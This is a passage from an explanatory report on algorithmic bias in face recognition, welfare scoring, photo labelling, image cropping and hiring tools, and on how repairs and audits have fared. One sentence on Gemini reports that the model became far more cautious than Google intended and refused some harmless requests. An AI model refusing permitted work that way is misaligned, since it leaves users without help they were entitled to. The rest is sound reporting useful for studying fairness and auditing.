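The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores are on a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3051, so any threshold between the two produced no errors for any group.

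Errors return outside that range. The comparison between the two products is fairer if the other product's threshold is set to give roughly the same overall rate of false matches as Cognitec's does at 0.8.

| | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found, all groups | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positive rate, all groups | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
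| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

This improvement comes from the algorithm, not just the setting. The remaining gaps at this threshold are small enough to be due to chance, although the rate for white people is higher than Cognitec's.

At a lower threshold of 2010, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not count the ethnic differences as significant, because its test compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and gave a *p*-value of 0.068. Taken alone, the gap between Black and white women is about 2.3 times its standard error, which would normally count as significant. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate disparity at low thresholds.

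Setting the threshold too high also causes unequal errors. At a threshold of 7727, the new software missed 9.8% of true matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men.

The perfect range may shrink or vanish in use. Nineteen million images will probably include some wrong faces that score above 3051, and poor pictures of the right person may score below 3981. Police would then again have to choose between missed suspects and false matches, and in 2024 they chose more false matches. The *Summary* accurately says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office shortens this to "without bias", which the test does not support for every setting.

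### Larger tests in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests, which compare many developers' algorithms across groups defined by sex, age and region of birth. According to CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure apparently comes from NIST's tests.

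That ratio is larger than the "almost 100 times" for Cognitec, but this does not show that the American system is worse, because the ratio compares two extremes among many narrow groups, while the British figure compares two broad ones. A ratio also does not show how large the risk is. If the rate were one in a million comparisons for the men, it would still be only about one in 2,800 for the women. A police force would need to know the rate for each group at the threshold it planned to use.

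The American result is still a reason to doubt that perfect scores on 401 volunteers prove an algorithm unbiased. The leading system in a large test can have a big disparity in groups that a small test barely covers. The British volunteers had a median age of 30, and the laboratory combined everyone over 41 into one group, so its test could not have measured the error rate for Black women over 65.

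### The government's plans

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising forces the algorithm "from next year". Police have therefore continued to use the Cognitec software for more than two years after learning of its bias.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law on police face recognition, a code of practice and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use tools that had been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. The watchdog would take over and extend the work of existing regulators, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Campaigners, including Big Brother Watch in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026),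 had long complained that no specific law governed the technology.

The police already had the results of an independent test when they lowered the threshold in 2024, so a duty to test would not have prevented that decision. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software would even have passed a test for unequal false matches. The new rules will do more if they apply to the threshold each force actually uses, and require forces to publish that threshold and record what happened to the people their searches returned.

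## Repairs and what re-testing found

UK police greatly reduced the bias by raising their match threshold in 2024, but they reversed the change because of its drawbacks for them. Other repairs seemed to have no such drawbacks but then failed on new cases, where the disparity came back or a different group became worse off. This happened to Amsterdam's welfare department in 2023, after about four years of work on a model designed to be fair.

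### Where a repair can act

Asudeh (2020), in lecture slides on scoring systems, sorts repairs by whether they come before, during or after training.

Before training, a developer can gather new data or change the weight given to existing records. New data helps most when a group has too few examples, but collecting it can cause harm. IBM built a set of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them for consent. In 2019, contractors hired by Google to scan the faces of people with dark skin reportedly targeted homeless people and students (The New York Times, *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023).

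During training, the developer can change the objective, as the hospital researchers did when they trained a model to predict illness instead of cost. After training, the developer can keep the model as it is and change how its output is used, as Meta does when it adjusts the bids for housing ads. The developer can also set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose hiring software misses 20% of the good workers in group A and 36% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold until the software misses 20% there too would close the gap, but an employer who did this by race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment. The crudest repair is to block an output altogether.

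Each repair needs a test on new, live cases. The developer chose it because it improved the results on the data at hand, so those results overstate how well it works. A threshold that equalises misses among last year's applicants may not do so among next year's. New training photographs may resemble the test set more than they resemble the pictures customers submit. A new target variable has errors of its own, and blocking an output hides whether the model still makes the mistake. Any repair can also move errors to a group that nobody was checking.

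### Reweighting ten records

Reweighting leaves the records as they are but makes some of them count for more in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a record with trait *s* and outcome *c* the weight

*W*(*s*, *c*) = [*n*(*s*) × *n*(*c*)] / [*n* × *n*(*s*, *c*)].

Here *n* is the number of records, *n*(*s*) the number with the trait, *n*(*c*) the number with the outcome and *n*(*s*, *c*) the number with both. The weight is the number of records expected to have both if the trait and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number that actually have both.

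Their example has five men and five women who applied for a job. Four of the men and two of the women got it.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Women hired | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes. In training, an error on the one rejected man now counts as much as errors on all three rejected women combined.

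Reweighting can reduce a gap that deleting the trait does not. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census data, the gap between men and women in its predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it, because other columns served as proxies for sex. Membership in the women's society was such a proxy in the earlier example, where an employer hired 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 equally good women. Reweighting that data brings the hiring rate to 35% for both sexes, and for both members and non-members of the society, so membership no longer helps the model predict who was hired.

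That example is simple because society membership made no difference among women. In real data, inputs may relate to outcomes differently in each group, so a model trained on balanced records can still treat the groups unequally. Kamiran and Calders found that their methods reduced the disparity in predictions compared with doing nothing.

They also describe a more intrusive method that changes the recorded outcomes. With five people of each sex and a hiring gap of 0.4, closing the gap takes 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 swap. The developer swaps the results of the rejected woman who looked most likely to get the job and the hired man who looked least likely. This alters as few records as possible, but the developer then trains the model on outcomes that never happened.

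Reweighting has two practical limits. It equalises how often each group has the good outcome in the training data, but this does not necessarily equalise the model's errors across groups. It also balances only the trait the developer names. Liang, Hsieh and Lee point out that the usual weights account only for sensitive attributes, and they propose weights that also use the other inputs.

### Re-testing the face analysis products

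*Gender Shades* tested software that labels a face as male or female. Its disclosure followed a practice from computer security, in which someone who discovers a weakness reports it privately and gives the vendor time to respond before publishing. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ were sent the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The results became public, with the names, on 9 February 2018.

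IBM released a new version 66 days after the *Gender Shades* audit, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, August 2018 |
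|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | – | 22.50% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | – | 31.37% | 31.4 points |

In the three products from the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, with no large rise in errors for any group. Because the products were re-tested on the same pictures, improvements this large also show that poor lighting or the sharpness of the portraits had not made the original test impossible for darker faces.

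IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% from its own version of the test. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini took whichever answer the software scored as more likely. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer would see the higher error rate.

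### What public naming can explain

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to know whether their products had improved, stayed the same or got worse. The table therefore can't be read as an experiment comparing the three companies targeted by the first audit with the two that were not. Five companies are also very few, and the researchers did not choose them at random. These limits weaken Raji and Buolamwini's conclusion that the audit reduced disparities more in the products it targeted.

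The companies' own statements are better evidence of the audit's influence than the timing of their repairs. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and both described better training data as part of the repair. The audit very likely influenced them. Face++ said little in English, so timing is the only evidence in its case.

Even for IBM and Microsoft, the study cannot separate the effect of being named from the effects of a private warning, press coverage or the wish to keep up with a rival. Raji and Buolamwini think competition mattered and recommend naming several companies at once. Their view seems plausible, but testing it would require audits in which some companies get only the private warning.

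Another weakness of the re-test is that it used the same portraits. The researchers had not given the set to any company, but the published paper contained enough detail to rebuild it. A company could therefore have tuned its product to politicians' portraits without improving it much for other pictures. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this and suggest a second balanced set of faces. The re-test also omitted faces that the software failed to detect.

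A company may also repair only the task the auditors measured. A good score on guessing gender doesn't show that a system matches faces accurately, because the tasks are different. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms judged whether two pictures showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

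IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and shut the service down, so nobody can now test how well its repair lasted.

### A welfare model built to be fair

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted it to replace the caseworker who reads each welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

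Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. Amsterdam left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Rather than 500 decision trees like Rotterdam's, it chose an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a person can see what raised a score. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness handbook* explains that such models appeal because they let staff check whether the decisions rest on correct assumptions.

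The training data was limited to about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label the model learned to predict, "investigation-worthy", depended partly on the investigator's judgement. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real welfare population.

### The first bias and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

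The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which is unusual. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often.

All these comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the first model.

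| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure understated the disparity among people who had done nothing wrong. In that group, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch ones to be flagged, compared with 1.3 times on the city's measure. The figures imply that the data counted 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones as worth investigating, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag. Even if a repair had equalized the city's measure on these data, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times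 as likely as an innocent Dutch one to face an investigation. In the last row, though, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

The city then reweighted its training data by nationality. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. It did not try to correct any other disparity.

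On the old applications, reweighting made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had also already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, which the city had not looked for, and reweighting substantially widened that gap too.

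Better inputs or labels could still improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs between measures as a mathematical certainty.

### The live pilot

For about three months in mid-2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now had consequences. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The disparities had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

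The model probably flagged too many applicants because half of the cases it was trained on were worth investigating, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have compensated by raising the threshold of 0.56. The reversal is harder to explain.

The balance may have been lost because the share of applicants with real errors changed. Suppose the repaired model wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group, and that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants are worth investigating, as in the earlier data. It then flags 28% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 37% of the innocent non-Dutch ones. If only 10% of each group are worth investigating in live use, the same model will wrongly flag 25% of all Dutch applicants and 34% of all non-Dutch ones. But this would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, and the opposite happened in the pilot, so something else must also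 have contributed.

Chance may account for part of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of people overall, a 22% relative difference between the sexes would be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The investigators may also have contributed. A flag counts as wrong only if they conclude there was nothing to look into, so if they were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the flags on those applicants would have looked more justified.

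The reporters could not settle this because European data protection law barred the city from giving them individual records. Instead, they wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for eight ways of grouping applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The arrangement required trust. The city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the main results agreed with the city's internal reports.

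The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. In one, a person reviewed every application alongside the model; in the other, the model had fully replaced the old screening, in which case it could only be compared with earlier results.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

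The people involved drew different lessons, the Pulitzer Center reports. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, had supported the project but now rules out using AI to evaluate applications, saying that perhaps its time has not yet come.

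Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the beginning. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect, for example, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He suggested the city look for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate.

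Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold the software to a higher standard. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

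Stopping was the right response to the results, since the model had failed at both of its aims. The pilot exposed the fault after 1,600 applications, whereas Rotterdam's came to light only after years of use. But the pilot is weak evidence that no such model could work, because the threshold was plainly unsuitable and the labels were doubtful. It also does not vindicate the caseworkers. De Zwart's and the council's objections would apply even to a model that passed.

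The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the city's claims from before the pilot, including that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Another city that relied on the entry could repeat the experiment without learning the pilot's results.

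### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. An executive promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

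Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and asked too few employees to try the feature before its release. If they are right, the block addressed neither cause.

The gap also seems to have grown. In 2018 WIRED found that Google Photos could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or anything under the word "monkey", but could still find baboons. In 2023 The New York Times tested the app with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys or baboons. Apple's photo app had the same gap, except that it found a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape by reading the text.

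The block prevents one particular insult almost perfectly, and users lose very little by it. Google said it kept the block because the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label, at least for a while. With billions of users, even a very rare error will happen to somebody, which would be a good argument for the block even if the model had become excellent.

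Nobody outside Google can tell whether its image-recognition software still mistakes people for gorillas. In 2023, Google's search tool Lens would not name a gorilla, but it responded to a picture of one with pictures of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise the animal, but it does not show that the software had stopped confusing people with gorillas. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* argues that nobody can identify the cause of such errors without an independent audit. Google could easily check for the errors itself by turning off the block on the gorilla label internally, running a large and varied set of faces through the model, and counting the mistakes.

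Blocking an output in one product also doesn't prevent similar errors in later products. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person familiar with the matter. This time Google had tested for the fault before release, and it fixed the problem before customers had the feature.

Google has since brought its Gemini models into Photos search, so the 2023 results may not describe the current app, and it is unclear whether gorillas are still missing from search results. Google still seems to block searches for some other subjects by word. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the same plants. The model can still recognise something when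 a word for it is blocked, so another word may find it, much as "baboon" once did when "monkey" was blocked.

### Gemini's historical images

Google's image generator, Gemini, had the opposite problem in February 2024. Image generators learn from pictures in which some kinds of people are scarce, and earlier ones had often drawn mostly white men when asked for a chief executive, for example. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, it drew people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew America's founders as people of colour.

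Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes for the failure. The tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people had not accounted for requests where it clearly should not, and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests.

The original fault was real, and variety is a sensible repair when a request leaves the person's appearance open, as a request for a doctor does. But a request for a German soldier of 1943 implies a good deal about race and sex without mentioning either. A test that used only open requests would have shown the repair working, with better scores the more strongly Google tuned the model for variety. To find the new fault, testers also needed requests in which history or the user's own words determined how the person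 should look, and they had to count inaccurate pictures as errors.

In August 2024 Google began to restore images of people, using a newer model called Imagen 3 and starting with paying customers.

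## Who reports faults and which audits are required

Users found the faults in Google Photos and Gemini after release, while Google's testers found the one in the Nest camera before customers had the feature. Researchers, reporters and regulators have found others, and each group needs something different to find faults.

| Who finds the fault | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | To see the output and recognise that it is wrong | Google Photos |
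| Outside researchers | Access to the product, and cases with known answers | *Gender Shades* |
| Reporters | Documents, often through freedom of information law | Rotterdam's welfare model |
| Regulators | Power to demand records, and staff who can analyse them | The Apple Card investigation |
| Internal teams | Time to test, and authority to stop a release | Amsterdam's pilot |

Usually only an internal team can find a fault before the system has affected anyone. Regulators depend on what others tell them. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, learned of the bias in police face searches only about a week before the public did.

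### Twitter's image crop

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop pictures for its timeline. The model had learned from recordings of where people look in pictures. It gave each point in a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted pictures that each contained a Black person and a white person, and complained that the crop favoured the white one. In one example, which Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, it kept cutting out Barack Obama in favour of a white politician.

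Twitter tested for this bias before release and found none, according to its post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). For each pair of groups, it ran 200 trials, each time joining a face from each group into one picture and recording which face scored higher. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If white faces really scored higher 54% of the time, the test would miss the bias about four times in five.

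The company then ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used 2,788 pictures of Black and white celebrities and drew 10,000 random pairs for each combination of groups. A model with no preference would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from 50%, which correspond to these shares:

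| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of crops |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The published margin of error is 1 point, but it covers only the random choice of pairs. The set had 213 white women, so each of their pictures came up dozens of times. A rough calculation that counts each picture once gives a margin of 4 or 5 points for the comparison between women and about 3 points for the comparison between men. The model's preference for white women therefore probably extends beyond these celebrities, but its preference for white men could be due to chance.

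The pictures' backgrounds seem to have affected the results. Most were dark, which makes light skin stand out. When the researchers scored each picture alone and then compared the scores, the preference for white women shrank and the preference among men switched to Black men. In a Twitter user's test of 92 pairs on white backgrounds, the model had favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues call the background explanation speculative, and they did not check whether the eye-tracking data was also biased.

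The rule for choosing the crop amplified small differences in score. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.50, the crop centres on the first every time someone posts the picture.

Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. In 100 pictures of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the software cropped to something like the number on a sports shirt.

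Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting Twitter's model until it chose each group half the time would not be enough, because the meaning of a crop depends on the context. Cutting a darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers means something different from cutting them out of a picture of two criminals, and an average over many pictures cannot capture that difference. In May 2021 Twitter began showing pictures of standard proportions in full, having concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". This repair was easy because the task hardly needed a model, whereas a hospital with too few places in a care programme still has to choose patients.

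### The bias bounty

Software companies often pay outsiders who report security weaknesses, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) applied the idea to discrimination. For a week that summer, anyone could examine the cropping model and its code and submit evidence of harm. Judges scored the submissions.

Twitter's bias bounty drew more than 30 entries. The winner altered faces to see what raised their scores, and found that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Other entrants showed that the model rarely picked people with white hair, favoured emojis with lighter skin, and favoured English script over Arabic. Twitter's own tests had compared only race and sex, so they could not have revealed a bias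 against old people or Arabic. A member of its ethics team said Twitter would have needed a year to find all these biases itself.

Kayser-Bril doubts that such bounties will spread. Twitter paid five winners $7,000 in total, while a single security bug earns over $10,000 on average. Companies pay well for reports of security bugs because customers care about security and the law requires companies to disclose data breaches, but they have no similar reason to pay for reports of bias. Twitter had also chosen a fairly unimportant algorithm, its image crop, which anyone could already test by posting pictures and which the company was already phasing out. A bounty on the system that matches users to ads would have been a more serious test of the idea.

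### User reports and incident databases

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, propose a way to use outsiders' knowledge that takes fewer resources. Users write a sentence or two about how or why a model failed, and developers look for patterns in these reports. One good bug report can be enough to fix ordinary software, but a model's developer needs many reports of the same problem.

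The researchers built Deblinder, a tool that groups similar reports and helps the developer check a suspected pattern against further pictures. They tried it on a model that detects whether someone is wearing glasses, using reports from paid online workers. The model was more than 99% accurate overall, but ten AI practitioners who used the tool still found consistent failures. Retraining on more pictures of the kinds they identified improved the model.

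Users can report faults only if they understand the input and see the model's output. Anyone can tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. But a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, and a woman whom Facebook never shows a job ad doesn't know there is anything to report.

Public collections of failures have the same gap. The AI Incident Database, a website that gathers accounts of harm from AI systems, relies mostly on news stories. A case can appear there only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and gets it published. Patients whom the hospital score ranked too low had no way to know about the error. Faults that companies find and fix privately are usually missing too, although other developers could learn from them. Readers can use the database to learn what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, since a company with many entries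 may have more users or attract more press.

### Auditing before release

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe how a company's own auditors can look for faults before release. The process has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. In mapping, they record who is building each part and interview them. They also begin a list of the ways the product could fail, a method borrowed from safety engineering.
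3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents on the model and its data. These include a model card, which gives intended uses and performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains how the data was collected. If documents are missing, the auditors may have the developers write them.
4. In testing, they try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
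5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan for repairs, or recommend against release.

The paper follows two invented projects through these stages. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, auditors find that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data are aged 45 or under. The company could add more varied faces and leave the feature off unless the customer chooses it. The audit might end the other project, a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a miss could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could break up a family.

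Internal auditors have the full access that outsiders usually lack, but they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The company also decides how close error rates must be between groups for the product to be acceptable, because the audit method does not set a threshold. In aviation and medical devices, internal audits are part of a system that also includes outside regulation.

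There is little public evidence of how many companies audit their systems for discrimination or what most audits find, because companies seldom have to publish the results. Twitter tested its image-cropping system before release, but ran too few trials. Firms that audit hiring tools have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then kept it private.

### What New York City requires employers to compute

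New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified, according to the city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent.

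For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes the selection ratio (the city's term is "impact ratio") for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

A ratio based on the median score can fail to show a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's.

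The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. The law also does not require anyone to check for bias by age or disability, or to test whether the tool predicts job performance. As Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Both are difficult because the law applies to employers, while the vendors usually hold the model and its training data.

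### Few audits, mostly with good results

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

An employer that has not posted an audit has not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without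 a posted audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The same discretion biases the published results. Of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Both could be true if employers with good results are more likely to publish. Suppose 100 employers use these tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If 20% of those with good results publish and only 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees ten good audits and one bad one.

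Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published bad ratio could become evidence in it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. They cannot prove that employers are withholding bad results, but their findings are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

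### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is much higher than the 2.3% chance of a low ratio that Wright and colleagues' figures imply, partly because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low and an audit reported 20 of them, more than a third of audits would include at least one low ratio. The later audits may account for the rest of the difference. Small groups also produce some low ratios by chance, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

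Missing data makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

*s* / (*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

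By this calculation, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

The law allows audits to use test data instead of data from real hiring if an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, so a published audit may cover few or none of the employer's own applicants.

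### Enforcement and the arguments over the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department responsible for enforcement relies on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including training staff and asking for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

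Handling complaint calls better will help only a little, because applicants can rarely know enough to complain. They would have to know that software had scored them and that the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply.

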